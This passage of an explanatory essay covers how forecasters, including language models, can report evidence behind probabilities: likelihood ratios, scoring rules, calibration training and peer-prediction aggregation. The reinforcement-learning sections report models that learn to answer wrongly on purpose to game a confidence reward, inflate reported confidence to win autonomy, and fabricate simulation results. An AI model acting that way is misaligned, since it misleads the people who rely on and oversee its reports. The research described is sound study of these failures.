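Good's proof shows how one person should value evidence. It doesn't show that a second person should adopt the first one's value, as Lund and Iyer answered. They also quoted forensic writers who had advised experts to tell a court "my evidence multiplies the odds X times", so the straw man charge is not entirely fair. But both sides agree on the main point, that the recipient has to decide how much weight to give the expert's number.

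A reader can use a language model's test record to decide how much weight to give the likelihood ratios it reports, and such a record is far easier to collect for a model than for a human expert. Suppose a model reports a ratio near 6 on 12% of the questions that turn out true and on 3% of those that turn out false. The reader should then treat its "6" as 4, which moves a 20% prior to 50%. The test questions must have been resolved after the model's training ended, or it may remember the answers.

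Such a record also makes it possible to check likelihood ratios against outcomes, though no single outcome is enough. Over many questions, an accurate ratio of 6 should be six times as frequent among the true claims as among the false ones. This answers a commenter on *Should we be using Likelihood Ratios in everyday conversation*, a forum post that proposes doing so, who objected that outcomes can test a probability but not a likelihood ratio.

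### Separate scales for likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, uses one scale for probability and another for the evidence behind it. On the likelihood scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. *Uncertainty* (2022) explains that the confidence scale rates the amount of evidence and how far experts agree. IPCC authors can also give these two ratings separately, as in "limited evidence, medium agreement", so that readers can tell whether confidence is low because there are few studies or because the studies conflict.

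US intelligence analysts make a similar separation under Intelligence Community Directive 203, their standard for analytic writing. In the directive, "likely" means a probability of 55–80%, and a confidence level describes the sources and reasoning behind a judgement. To avoid confusion, analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

A confidence rating takes only one or two words, but people have struggled to use it consistently. *Confident, likely, or both?*, a study of three IPCC reports, notes earlier criticism that authors applied the scales inconsistently and that the differences between the scales remained unclear. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* argues that "medium confidence" at the end of a general statement adds little more than "we think that".

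Readers also can't calculate anything from "low confidence". The number of observations, which distinguished Ahmed from Beatrice, would be more useful, but there are no observations to count for a one-off event like the metro opening. Readers also can't tell from a count or a rating what the evidence was, so they wouldn't know if two forecasts of "60%, low confidence" rested on the same newspaper article.

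### Conditional probabilities

Conditional probabilities show in numbers how easily a forecast would change. The metro forecast would go from 60% to either 85% or 10% after a single inspection, so it is not settled. A reader who hears in May that the inspectors have approved the signals can update to 85% without consulting the model again.

She can also work out the probability q that the model assigns to approval. Since 0.85q + 0.10(1 − q) must equal 0.60, q is 2/3. Approval would move the odds from 1.5 to 5.67, so its likelihood ratio is 3.8.

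These calculations assume that the model's probabilities are consistent with each other. If it separately gave approval a 40% chance, its two conditional forecasts would imply a 40% chance of opening on time, not 60%. The average of a forecaster's possible future probabilities, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is, must equal its present probability. Statisticians call this the *martingale property*. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) cites experiments from 2024 in which language models violated it on simulated data.

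The main drawback is that the number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no condition. Ten conditions have 1,024 combinations, so a forecaster must choose the few that matter. Conditional probabilities also describe evidence that hasn't arrived yet, so they don't help an aggregator find overlap in the evidence behind the 60%.

### Itemised lists and raw documents

An itemised list does help an aggregator avoid counting shared evidence twice. Suppose a second model also starts at 20% and reaches 60%, using the operator's announcement (×4) and a supplier's statement that it has delivered the trains (×1.5). An aggregator who sees only each model's total ratio of 6 might multiply them and get odds of 0.25 × 6 × 6 = 9, or 90%. With both lists, she can count the shared announcement once and get 0.25 × 4 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.5 = 2.25, or 69%.

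Items in a list can still depend on each other without the list showing it. If the newspaper took its story about the drivers from the operator's announcement, the story adds no evidence and the ×3 should be ×1. The first model's forecast then falls from 60% to 33%. To avoid counting the same evidence twice, the forecaster has to judge each item given all the items above it, which takes more work than judging each alone.

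*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* describes a cruder correction. A language model estimates how probable each new piece of evidence is under each answer. The system then multiplies each resulting log likelihood ratio by a coefficient, which can be below 1 to offset double-counting. With a coefficient of 0.5, the total ratio of 6 in the metro forecast becomes √6 = 2.45, and the forecast becomes 38%. But the coefficient discounts independent evidence as much as repeated evidence. The researchers also chose it using the same questions they tested it on, so it may not suit new ones.

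Attaching the source documents shows the most of what the forecaster read. Lund and Iyer illustrate the advantage with a machine that tosses a coin eight times and gets five heads followed by three tails. Someone sure that the coin is fair puts the chance that the next toss is heads at 0.5. Someone with no idea of the coin's bias says 0.6, and someone who suspects that each toss depends on the last says about 0.3. All three reason coherently from the same tosses, and a reader who has the tosses can work out a probability from her own assumptions.

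Raw evidence takes the most effort to read, and some of it is useless without expertise. Few jurors could interpret the mass spectrometer output that an expert used to compare two pieces of glass. This matters less when the aggregator is itself a language model that can read hundreds of pages quickly. But no attachment can include what the forecaster learned in training, such as its general sense of how much to trust a metro operator's announcements.

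### The case for one number

Most readers combine evidence badly, which is a good practical argument for leaving all this out and publishing one best estimate. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* recommends likelihood ratios but acknowledges that lay people find them difficult, and Gittelson and colleagues think it very unlikely that jurors reason explicitly in prior and posterior odds. A commuter deciding whether to renew her bus pass would probably do worse by adjusting the metro forecast herself than by accepting 60%.

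*Reporting Bayes factors or probabilities to decision makers of unknown loss functions* (Bickel, 2016) works out which number to publish when several are defensible. Each reader acts on a claim if its odds exceed a threshold, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be for her. The scientist doesn't know these thresholds, so Bickel assumes they are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The number of readers misled by a badly chosen number is then proportional to its distance from the better number on that scale. The safest choice is therefore the midpoint of the defensible range on that scale, which is the geometric mean of its two ends. If the defensible likelihood ratios run from 2 to 18, the scientist should report √(2 × 18) = 6.

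This argument works for final readers, who act on a single forecast, but not for aggregators, who will combine the number with others whatever the forecaster intended. Two models' forecasts of 60% might combine to 60%, 69% or 90%, depending on what evidence the models share. A forecaster can serve both groups by giving the best estimate first, then the itemised list. Final readers can also become aggregators without noticing. The commuter who hears "60%" from two chatbots may well feel surer after the second answer, even if both chatbots read the same news.

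### Whether language models can supply coherent ratios

A language model can write any of these forms, but its figures might not agree with one another. *BASIL* (2025) describes a direct check. Researchers ask a model for its prior, its posterior, and the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and if it is false. They then compare the model's posterior with the one Bayes' rule gives from the other figures.

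Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, but they used the probabilities that models assign to text instead of asking models to state numbers. For example, they compared the probability a model assigned to "I prefer reading social observers" after "My favourite author is Jane Austen" with its probability after the same sentence about Shakespeare, which gave the model's likelihood ratio. They then reversed the order and measured how far the remark about social observers moved the model towards Austen.

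Over 6,460 such cases, the correlation between the log likelihood ratios and the actual changes in log odds ranged from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen model with about 15 billion parameters. Larger models generally did better, but all of them updated too little. In the ten models for which Imran and colleagues give details, the log odds changed by only 0.30 to 0.48 for each unit of the model's own log likelihood ratio, when they should have changed by 1. Noise in the measured ratios may explain some of this shortfall, because it lowers the estimated change per unit. The models were trained only to predict text, so the results are weak evidence about current chatbots.

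*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested newer models, including some that can write out their reasoning before answering. It used invented families of proteins so that the models couldn't rely on memory. Each model received prior probabilities for eight protein classes, a full statistical description of each class and the results of up to six experiments. It then had to give the posterior probabilities and choose the next experiment.

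Without written reasoning, all five models' final probabilities for the correct class were at least 30 percentage points below those of an exact Bayesian calculation that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the exact posteriors, and Gemma-4-31B matched the Bayesian calculation throughout. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly when it could only reason in text. Models limited to text identified the need for a simulation and then made up its results. When Gemini could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and closed the gap.

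So arithmetic is no longer much of an obstacle to stating evidence in Bayesian form. But the protein test supplied every likelihood, and nobody can tell a model how probable an operator's announcement would be if a metro line were going to be late. Filbry and colleagues' other test, a game of twenty questions about animals, was closer to the metro case because the models had to supply the likelihoods themselves. With reasoning, Gemma-4-31B's updates mostly agreed with its own likelihoods for up to ten questions, but those likelihoods could still be wrong.

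Consistency also depended on how the researchers asked. Filbry and colleagues took real forecasting questions and asked models for the probabilities of related events, such as a film scoring at least 95% with critics and the same film scoring at least 90%. The film can't be less likely to reach 90% than 95%. When they asked about each event in a separate conversation, the answers broke a basic rule of probability in more than half the cases for almost every model and rule they tested. When they asked within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a rule in 3 of the 30 cases and Gemma-4-31B in one.

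An aggregator should ask for the prior, the likelihood ratios and the final probability in the same conversation. The figures will then usually be consistent with each other. But a model that starts with a prior of 20% and has already arrived at 60% can make them consistent by choosing ratios that multiply to 6, whether or not that evidence affected its estimate.

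## What scoring rules can and cannot draw out

An aggregator needs some reason to believe a forecaster's account of its evidence. One approach is to pay forecasters, or train models, so that a true report earns a higher reward on average than a false one. Statisticians have known how to do this for probabilities since the 1950s. Similar rewards can also draw out how much evidence lies behind a probability, provided the forecaster answers questions about more than one observable outcome. They give only indirect clues about what that evidence is.

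### Why honesty pays

A *scoring rule* is a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a score. The rule is *proper* if a forecaster can't get a higher expected score than by stating her true probability, and *strictly proper* if every other answer gives her a lower one. Two strictly proper rules are in wide use. For a stated probability q, they give these scores:

| Rule | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
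|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | −(1 − q)² | −q² |
| Logarithmic | ln q | ln(1 − q) |

The quadratic rule is the Brier score with a minus sign, so that higher is better. If the forecaster's true probability is p, her expected quadratic score is

−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p).

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports q. Under the quadratic rule, her expected score is −p(1 − p) − (q − p)². Only the second term depends on her report, and it is highest when q = p. For example, if she believes a metro line has a 60% chance of opening on time, she expects a score of −0.24 if she reports 60% and −0.28 if she reports 80%. Under the logarithmic rule, the slope of her expected score with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p, so her expected score is also highest there.

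The rules differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. Someone who gives 99.99% to an event that doesn't happen scores −1.0 under the quadratic rule and −9.2 under the logarithmic one, which has no lower limit.

### What a payment can elicit

In *Elicitability* (2023), Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues determined what else such payments can draw out. In their example, a drug company has studied what fraction of patients a new drug helps. It could falsify the study, and the regulator cannot check it. But the regulator can run its own small trial and pay the company according to how well its report fits the result. Information is *elicitable* if some payment rule makes the true report strictly best.

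Suppose the regulator gives the drug to one randomly chosen patient and records x = 1 if it works and x = 0 if it doesn't. The company reports a number μ and receives 1 − (μ − x)². Its best report is the mean of its belief about the fraction of patients for whom the drug works, say 60%.

A payment rule based on a single patient's outcome can't elicit more than the company's probability for that outcome. A company that is sure the fraction is 60% and one that thinks 30% and 90% are equally likely both give the patient a 60% chance, so any given report has the same expected payment for both. No payment rule can therefore make one report strictly best for the first company and a different report strictly best for the second.

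The companies give different probabilities that the drug works on both of two patients. The company that is sure of 60% gives 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The other, which thinks 30% and 90% are equally likely, gives (0.3² + 0.9²)/2 = 0.45. Subtracting the squared mean, 0.36, from each leaves the variance of that company's belief, which is 0 for the first and 0.09 for the second. So one patient's outcome is enough to elicit the mean, and a second patient's outcome makes it possible to elicit the variance too. Outcomes from more patients can elicit more about the shape of the belief, though Azrieli and colleagues note that no finite number of patients is enough to elicit its median.

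Payments based on an outcome can provably elicit only the forecaster's probability distribution over that outcome and anything that follows from that distribution. For a single yes-or-no event, the distribution is one number, the event's probability, so no scoring rule for such an event can elicit more than that.

In the metro example, one forecaster may have reached 60% by reading three documents, while another read nothing and has always thought 60% about right. If payment depends only on whether the line opens on time, both earn the same. Asking them to list their evidence as well doesn't help, because an invented list earns as much as a true one. Even a slight wish to save effort or appear well read could then lead a forecaster to give a false list.

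### More outcomes reveal how much evidence there is

*Elicitation for Aggregation* (Frongillo, Chen and Kash, 2014) uses extra outcomes to find out how many observations lie behind each forecast, which is how Ahmed and Beatrice differed. In its model, every forecaster starts with the same prior and sees some number of independent observations. The asker wants to combine the forecasts into the one she would make if she had seen all the observations herself.

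One further observation is sometimes enough to reveal how much evidence is behind a forecast. Suppose two birdwatchers each expect to see 4 birds a minute, and the asker will send someone to count for one minute tomorrow. If they knew the average rate was exactly 4, the standard model for such counts would give tomorrow's count a variance of 4. Each birdwatcher's uncertainty about the rate adds 4/n, where n is the number of minutes that person has watched, counting the prior as a little extra time. With n = 2 the variance is 6, and with n = 40 it is 4.1. The asker can elicit this variance by scoring forecasts of both the count and its square, and so learn how long each person watched.

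A yes-or-no trial has no separate variance to ask about, so the asker needs two of them. Suppose A and B have each watched some attempts at a procedure and want to estimate its success rate. Both began by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After a − 1 successes and b − 1 failures, the resulting belief is the distribution that statisticians call Beta(a, b), and its mean is a/(a + b). A's belief is Beta(3, 2), from two successes and one failure, so A says 60%. B says 30%, which could come from either of two very different records:

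| B's belief | What B saw | Next trial succeeds | Next two both succeed | Combined with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(3, 7) | 2 successes, 6 failures | 30% | 0.109 | 38% |
| Beta(30, 70) | 29 successes, 69 failures | 30% | 0.092 | 31% |

The probability that the next two trials both succeed differs between the two cases because a first success would change B's forecast more if B had seen little evidence. With Beta(3, 7), a success would raise B's forecast for the following trial from 30% to 4/11, or 36%, so the chance of two successes is 0.3 × 4/11 = 0.109. With Beta(30, 70), a success would raise the forecast only to 31/101, or 30.7%, so the chance of two successes is 0.092.

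To combine the beliefs, the asker adds the counts and subtracts the shared prior once, since both beliefs include it. If B has Beta(3, 7), the result is Beta(3 + 3 − 1, 2 + 7 − 1) = Beta(5, 8), with a mean of 5/13, or 38%. If B has Beta(30, 70), the result is Beta(32, 71), with a mean of 31%. A simple average of the two forecasts is 45% in both cases. Frongillo and colleagues ask for the probability that the two trials both succeed or both fail, which gives the asker the same information.

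The theory requires very precise answers. If the B with the longer record rounded 0.092 to 0.09, the asker would conclude that B had seen infinitely many trials, because 0.09 is exactly 0.3². The incentive is also weak. That B would lose only (0.109 − 0.092)², or about 0.0003 points, by giving the answer that goes with the shorter record. The asker can multiply all the scores to strengthen the incentive, but this doesn't help a forecaster who can't tell 0.109 from 0.092. Language models may have this limitation. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that when models learn to write their confidence as text, they end up giving only a handful of distinct values.

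This method also assumes that A and B watched different trials. If A's three trials were among the eight that B saw, the right combined answer is B's own 30%, not 38%. A and B would give the same answers about future trials whether or not their trials overlapped, so no payment based on future trials could reveal the overlap.

### Forecasts of intermediate events

A metro line opens only once, so the asker can't ask about a second trial. But she can ask about other events that she will be able to check along the way, and Azrieli and colleagues' theorem also applies to several events taken together. If she will learn both whether inspectors approve the signals by 1 May and whether the line opens by 30 June, she can elicit the forecaster's probability for each of the four combinations.

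In practice, it is easier to ask for three numbers: the probability of approval, the probability of opening on time with approval, and the probability of opening on time without it. The logarithmic score for a combination of outcomes splits into two parts, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. One part scores the forecast of the inspection, and the other scores only the conditional forecast that matches the inspection's result.

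Take the earlier forecast of 60%, which becomes 85% with approval and 10% without it. A second model might also forecast 60% and give approval the same two-thirds chance, but move only to 65% with approval and 50% without it. The scoring rule makes it strictly best for both models to report these numbers honestly. The asker might guess from the difference that the first model had read about the signal faults.

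Her guess about the reading could still be wrong. If both models said 85% and 10%, they might have read the same inspector's report, two independent ones, or none. Payments based on the inspection and the opening can't reveal which, because the models' beliefs about those events are the same in each case. The asker might be able to elicit more by also having the models predict other forecasters' reports. Scoring rules also give little incentive to forecast accurately under rare conditions, since a forecast that depends on a 2% event counts only 2% of the time.

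An asker who controls what a model reads can learn more by asking for a probability before the model sees any documents and again after each one, then scoring every answer against the final outcome. If the operator's announcement moves the model from 20% to 50%, for example, the announcement had a likelihood ratio of 4 for that model. Each answer is still a single probability, and the extra information comes from the asker's knowledge of what the model read between answers.

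*CALIBER* (2026) applies a similar method to reasoning instead of documents. It trains a model to state its confidence before and after it works on a problem, and treats the difference as a measure of how much the reasoning changed the model's uncertainty. Neither version can break down the first answer, which in the metro example is the 20% that the model drew from its training.

### Training models on their scores

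Developers can use a scoring rule as the reward when they train language models with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model writes many answers, each answer gets a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions and state its confidence. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus the quadratic score of the stated confidence.

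They measured calibration by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. On questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, a model rewarded only for correctness had a gap of 0.37. Adding the quadratic score cut the gap to 0.03, while accuracy hardly changed, going from 63.0% to 62.1%. On six other sets of questions that the models hadn't trained on, the gap fell from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still large, and accuracy rose from 53.9% to 56.2%. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports a similar result from calibration training, with the gap falling from 0.383 to 0.049 and accuracy rising from 34.5% to 35.8%.

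The reward for correctness is needed when a model chooses its own answer. Under the quadratic score alone, the best possible reward is 0, and a model can always get it by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that models learn to do this in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. The table gives the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model after training with different rewards on one set of questions.

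| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness + quadratic score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness + 2 × quadratic score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness + logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Quadratic score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Suppose a model has a probability p of being right and states it honestly. If correctness and the quadratic score have equal weight, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which always rises with p, so the model should give its best answer. If the quadratic score counts double, the expected reward is 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below 1/2. The model would then do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0. The logarithmic score raises this threshold to about 65%.

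The calculation doesn't predict how much a model will respond to the incentive during training. With the doubled quadratic score, accuracy fell almost to zero on one set of mathematics problems and barely changed on another. Tan and colleagues also found that a logarithmic score with a small enough weight did not reduce accuracy.

A forecaster who gives a probability for a fixed yes-or-no question can't cheat this way, because someone else has chosen the claim. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, could therefore base the reward on the quadratic score without a term for correctness. They trained a model with 14 billion parameters on news headlines and questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. Combining seven of the trained model's forecasts gave a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the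 untrained model, and the calibration gap fell from 0.089 to 0.062. Polymarket's prices did better on both measures, at 0.151 and 0.043.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, trained a forecasting model that also searches for its own news articles. Training raised the share of questions on which it favoured the right outcome from 41.6% to 50.5%, and lowered its Brier score, summed over each question's possible outcomes, from 0.731 to 0.626. To separate better searching from better judgement, they had the trained and untrained models forecast from the same fixed set of articles, and the trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 lower. They then gave the same reader the articles each model had found, and the reader's score was 0.011 to 0.016 lower with the trained model's articles than with the untrained model's.

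The scoring rule improved both the model's search for evidence and its use of that evidence, which makes sense because better evidence leads to better probabilities. But the model would have received the same score if it had not reported the evidence it found.

### When training changes the incentive

A strictly proper reward can still produce dishonest probabilities if the training method distorts it. GRPO, a method many developers use, samples several answers to the same question, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) compared three training methods with the same logarithmic reward and found that GRPO made models highly overconfident, while the other two methods produced well-calibrated models. It attributes the overconfidence to dividing by the standard deviation.

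Suppose an event has an 80% chance and a model's forecasts vary slightly around 80%. Their quadratic scores are about four times as spread out when the event doesn't happen as when it does. Dividing the scores for each outcome by their standard deviation therefore cuts the relative weight of the cases where the event doesn't happen to a quarter of what it should be. The model then learns as if the odds were 0.8 to 0.05, which is a probability of 94%. Once its forecasts reach 94%, the same calculation gives 98%.

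Among Turtel and colleagues' models without further safeguards, the one trained with standard GRPO put 39.3% of its forecasts in the lowest or highest tenth of the probability scale, compared with 7.9% for the one trained without the division. Ye and colleagues found that the division made probabilities worse but did not significantly change how often the model favoured the right outcome, so a developer who checked only accuracy would miss the problem.

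Better calibration may also reflect knowledge of which questions are hard rather than a closer reading of the evidence at hand. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks) to predict whether they would succeed. The training mainly helped them tell which tasks they would complete, and there was less evidence that it helped them tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. An aggregator would learn little about a particular attempt from such a forecast, even a well-calibrated one.

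### What happens to the reasoning text

These models usually write some reasoning before they give a probability, but the score depends only on the probability and the outcome. Training can change the reasoning in any way that improves the probability or leaves it unchanged, so a reader may not find the evidence there.

Turtel and colleagues found that, without safeguards, the model trained without GRPO's division sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-sentence or wrote nonsensical fragments. They added penalties for foreign-language passages, gibberish and missing explanations, and a bonus for explanation quality, which reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Such penalties make the text readable, but they don't reward the model for naming the evidence that mattered.

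Damani and colleagues prompted their model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence. When they told the trained model to skip this analysis, its calibration gap rose from 0.03 to 0.09. The model rewarded only for correctness had a gap of 0.37, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the written analysis. In mathematics, the analyses stayed generic and often didn't refer to particular steps of the solution. To improve them, they first trained the model on 500 analyses by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Calibration improved, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

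Rewards for correctness alone have a similar weakness. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 40 tasks and cut its reasoning short at different points to see whether its answer changed. On 19 tasks, the answer depended less on the reasoning after training than before. On 17, another model was less able to work out the answer from the reasoning alone. But both measures reliably improved on tasks where training raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points, perhaps because the model couldn't solve those without reasoning. A forecast that requires calculation may therefore come with more informative text than one the model can make immediately.

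Cautious wording isn't good evidence of doubt. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examined models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. Their outputs contained more hesitation and self-correction, but these passages did not correspond to lower internal confidence.

### When the forecaster cares about the decision

Proper scoring rules also rely on the forecaster caring only about the score, which is often not the case when somebody will act on the forecast. Suppose a firm will expand a factory if its manager gives at least a 50% chance of high demand, and it pays her by the quadratic rule. She believes the chance is 40%, but an expansion is worth 0.05 points to her. Saying 50% lowers her expected score by 0.1² = 0.01 points and gets her the expansion, so she does better by lying. If the firm multiplies the score by ten, she would lose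 0.1 points by lying and does better by being honest. But a manager who believes 45% would lose only 0.025 points, so she would still do better by lying.

If the firm knows what the expansion is worth to the manager, it can adjust her pay to cancel it out. Cowgill (2026), in *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs*, studies the case where only she knows. He proves that if the same two values, or *stakes*, are possible at every forecast, no payment rule that asks only for the forecast can both make honesty optimal and let the forecast affect the decision. The proof compares two managers with the same forecast and different stakes:

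- If both are honest, they make the same report and face the same payments. A small change in their forecast then changes their expected earnings by the same amount.
- The difference between their expected earnings is therefore the same at every forecast.
- That difference also equals the difference in their stakes multiplied by the probability of expansion, so the probability of expansion must be the same at every forecast.

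Cowgill's remedy is to ask the manager for her stake as well. In his example, stakes run from −1 to 1, and the firm expands if her reported stake and reported probability add up to at least 1. She pays 1 if the firm expands and demand turns out low. Her expected gain from expansion is her stake minus the probability of low demand, which is positive exactly when her true stake and true probability add up to more than 1. She can't gain by lying. But her payoff is the same for all reports that lead to the same decision, so the contract gets the decision right without giving her a strict incentive to report her exact probability.

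Language models can face the same conflict. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) considers models trained for calibration and also rewarded for acting autonomously. Suppose a developer gives a model more freedom to act without approval when it reports a higher probability q, and this adds 0.2q to its quadratic score. If the model's actual probability is p, its best report is then p + 0.1, which is ten percentage points too high. A larger bonus for autonomy would increase the exaggeration.

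A model that forecasts its own success can also change the event it is forecasting. For example, it could give wrong answers on purpose, and an agent could choose actions whose results are easier to predict. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) therefore recommends keeping the agent's behaviour fixed and using the score only to train the part that reports confidence.

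## Asking a forecaster what other forecasters will say

Payments tied to the outcome can't show whether two forecasters saw the same evidence, but an asker can often find out by having one predict the other's report. Take Jane and James again, who have each seen four heads and one tail and each say 39%. Suppose Jane knows which of her flips James also saw, but not how his other flips landed. If the asker pays her by the quadratic rule, her best prediction is the average of the reports he might give.

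| What Jane and James saw | Jane's prediction of James's report | Right combined answer |
|---|---|---|
| The same five flips | 39% | 39% |
| Ten different flips | 24% | 62% |
| The same four heads, but a different tail each | 55% | 24% |
| The same tail, but four different heads each | 14% | 76% |

If James made five flips of his own, Jane expects him to say 24%, a little above his 20% prior, because her own flips suggest that the coin may be weighted. If he saw her four heads and one flip she didn't see, she expects 55%. In that case, his actual report of 39% shows that the unseen flip was a tail. The four predictions all differ, so an asker who knows that one of these cases applies can tell which one.

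### Recovering a total exactly

*Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025) presents a general theory of such questions for forecasts of a numerical quantity instead of probabilities. In its simplest example, the quantity is a sum of independent signals that each average zero. Every forecaster sees one common signal and one private signal.

Suppose there are two forecasters, the common signal is 2, and the private signals are 1 and 0.5. The first forecaster reports 3, the second reports 2.5, and the true total is 3.5. From the two reports alone, the asker can't tell how much of each comes from the common signal. If all three signals vary equally, her best estimate is two-thirds of the sum of the reports, or 3.67.

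The asker then has the first forecaster predict the second one's report. The first forecaster knows that the report includes the common signal, 2, and expects the unseen private signal to be zero, so she predicts 2. The asker now knows the common part, subtracts it once from the sum of the reports, and gets 3 + 2.5 − 2 = 3.5, which is correct.

In this example, adding one forecaster's prediction of another's report lets the asker recover the total exactly, however many forecasters there are. The prediction matters more as the number of forecasters grows. With 100 forecasters, she has to subtract the common signal 99 times, which multiplies any error in her estimate of it by 99. The best rule that uses only the reports then leaves 96% of the total's variance unexplained.

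### Paying for the extra answer

The asker scores each forecast against the outcome, and scores a prediction of another forecaster's report against that report. Under a quadratic rule, a forecaster who predicts a report of q when the actual report is r scores 1 − (q − r)². The asker can extend the chain by having someone predict the prediction. The asker may score each answer only against the outcome or answers nearer to it, so every chain ends at the outcome instead of looping back.

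This makes honesty the only equilibrium, meaning the only set of strategies in which no forecaster could expect to gain by changing only her own. The second forecaster's payment for her report depends only on the total, so she does best by reporting what she truly expects. The first forecaster can rely on that, so she does best by predicting that report honestly. The same argument applies to anyone who predicts her prediction. If the asker instead paid two forecasters only for matching each other, both could say 0 and collect the full payment.

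The forecasters need to know how the signals arise and who sees which ones, though the asker doesn't. Frongillo and colleagues measure the burden on everyone in three ways:

- **Number of questions.** This is the total the asker has to put to the forecasters.
- **Depth of reasoning.** A forecast of the outcome has depth one, a prediction of that forecast has depth two, and so on.
- **Number of agents reasoned about.** Predicting the sum of 99 other people's forecasts has depth two but involves 100 people's information. Two people who predict each other's predictions over and over can reach any depth while thinking only about each other.

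### How many questions are enough

The general results assume that each possible group of forecasters has its own signal, which only its members see. With three forecasters, there are seven such signals. The signals are independent, and the quantity is their sum.

Frongillo and colleagues proved that n questions are enough to recover the total from n forecasters. The first forecaster estimates the total, and the second estimates how far the total will exceed the first one's report. The third estimates what will remain after subtracting both of those answers, and so on. Nobody sees anyone else's answer. In the example above, the second forecaster has seen 2.5 and expects the first to report the common 2, so she answers 0.5. Adding this to the first forecaster's answer of 3 gives 3.5. The drawback is that the last forecaster has to reason about all the others.

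If the asker can put only d questions to n forecasters, the lowest worst-case error is 1 − d/n, where error is the share of variance that her estimate leaves unexplained. With three questions and ten forecasters, it is 70%. Each further question reduces it by 1/n. She can achieve this minimum by choosing d forecasters at random and asking each what they would add. The worst case is when all the evidence is private, because nobody else can supply the signals of the forecasters she doesn't ask.

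Asking more questions can compensate for shallow reasoning. With 25 forecasters who can only forecast the total, the worst-case error is 85% if the asker takes a weighted sum of their answers. It falls to 55% if they can also predict one another's forecasts, and to 30% with one more level of prediction. However, the method that achieves this requires a question for every group of forecasters up to a maximum size. Reaching 55% takes 325 questions, with groups of up to two, and reaching 30% takes 2,625, with groups of up to three.

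The theory doesn't cover signals that depend on each other, and some of the earlier impossibility results still hold. In the matching-coins case, each person will correctly predict that the other says 50%, so the asker learns nothing from the extra question. But the question does let the asker distinguish the two cases in the three-clue example, where one expert saw clues 1 and 2, the other saw clues 2 and 3, and both reported 50%. If the clues are no, yes, no, the second expert knows that clue 2 is yes and predicts that the first will report 70%, whereas she predicts 30% if they are yes, no, yes.

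All these answers indicate how much of the evidence behind the forecasts is shared and how much is private, but not what the evidence is. In the metro line example, two models both forecast 60% after reading the operator's announcement. If extra questions established that their shared evidence had a likelihood ratio of 4, an aggregator could divide it out once and get 69%, the same answer she would get from itemised lists. But she wouldn't know that the shared evidence was the announcement, so if the operator later withdrew it, she couldn't tell that both forecasts needed correcting.

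### Pivoting

A simpler version of the extra question has done well in experiments on people. Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, asked each person for an estimate and a prediction of everyone else's average estimate, then combined the answers with a method they call *pivoting*. Peker (2022), in *Extracting the collective wisdom in probabilistic judgments*, proved that honest reporting is an equilibrium if proper scoring rules are used to score the estimate against the outcome and the prediction against the others' average.

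Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. Everyone sees the same sample of flips, half of them heads, and each person also sees a private sample of the same size. People give the two samples equal weight. In a large crowd, the private samples average 70% heads, so the estimates average 60%. Recruiting more people won't help, because each new estimate includes the same shared sample.

Each person expects the others' private samples to match her own estimate of the coin, which is 60% on average. The crowd's predictions of the average estimate therefore average 55%, halfway between 50% and 60%. The actual average is five points higher, which shows that the private evidence points upward. *Minimal pivoting* moves the average by this gap, to 65%. The right correction is the gap divided by the weight people give their private evidence, which here is 5/0.5 = 10 points and gives 70%. However, the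 asker usually doesn't know the weight.

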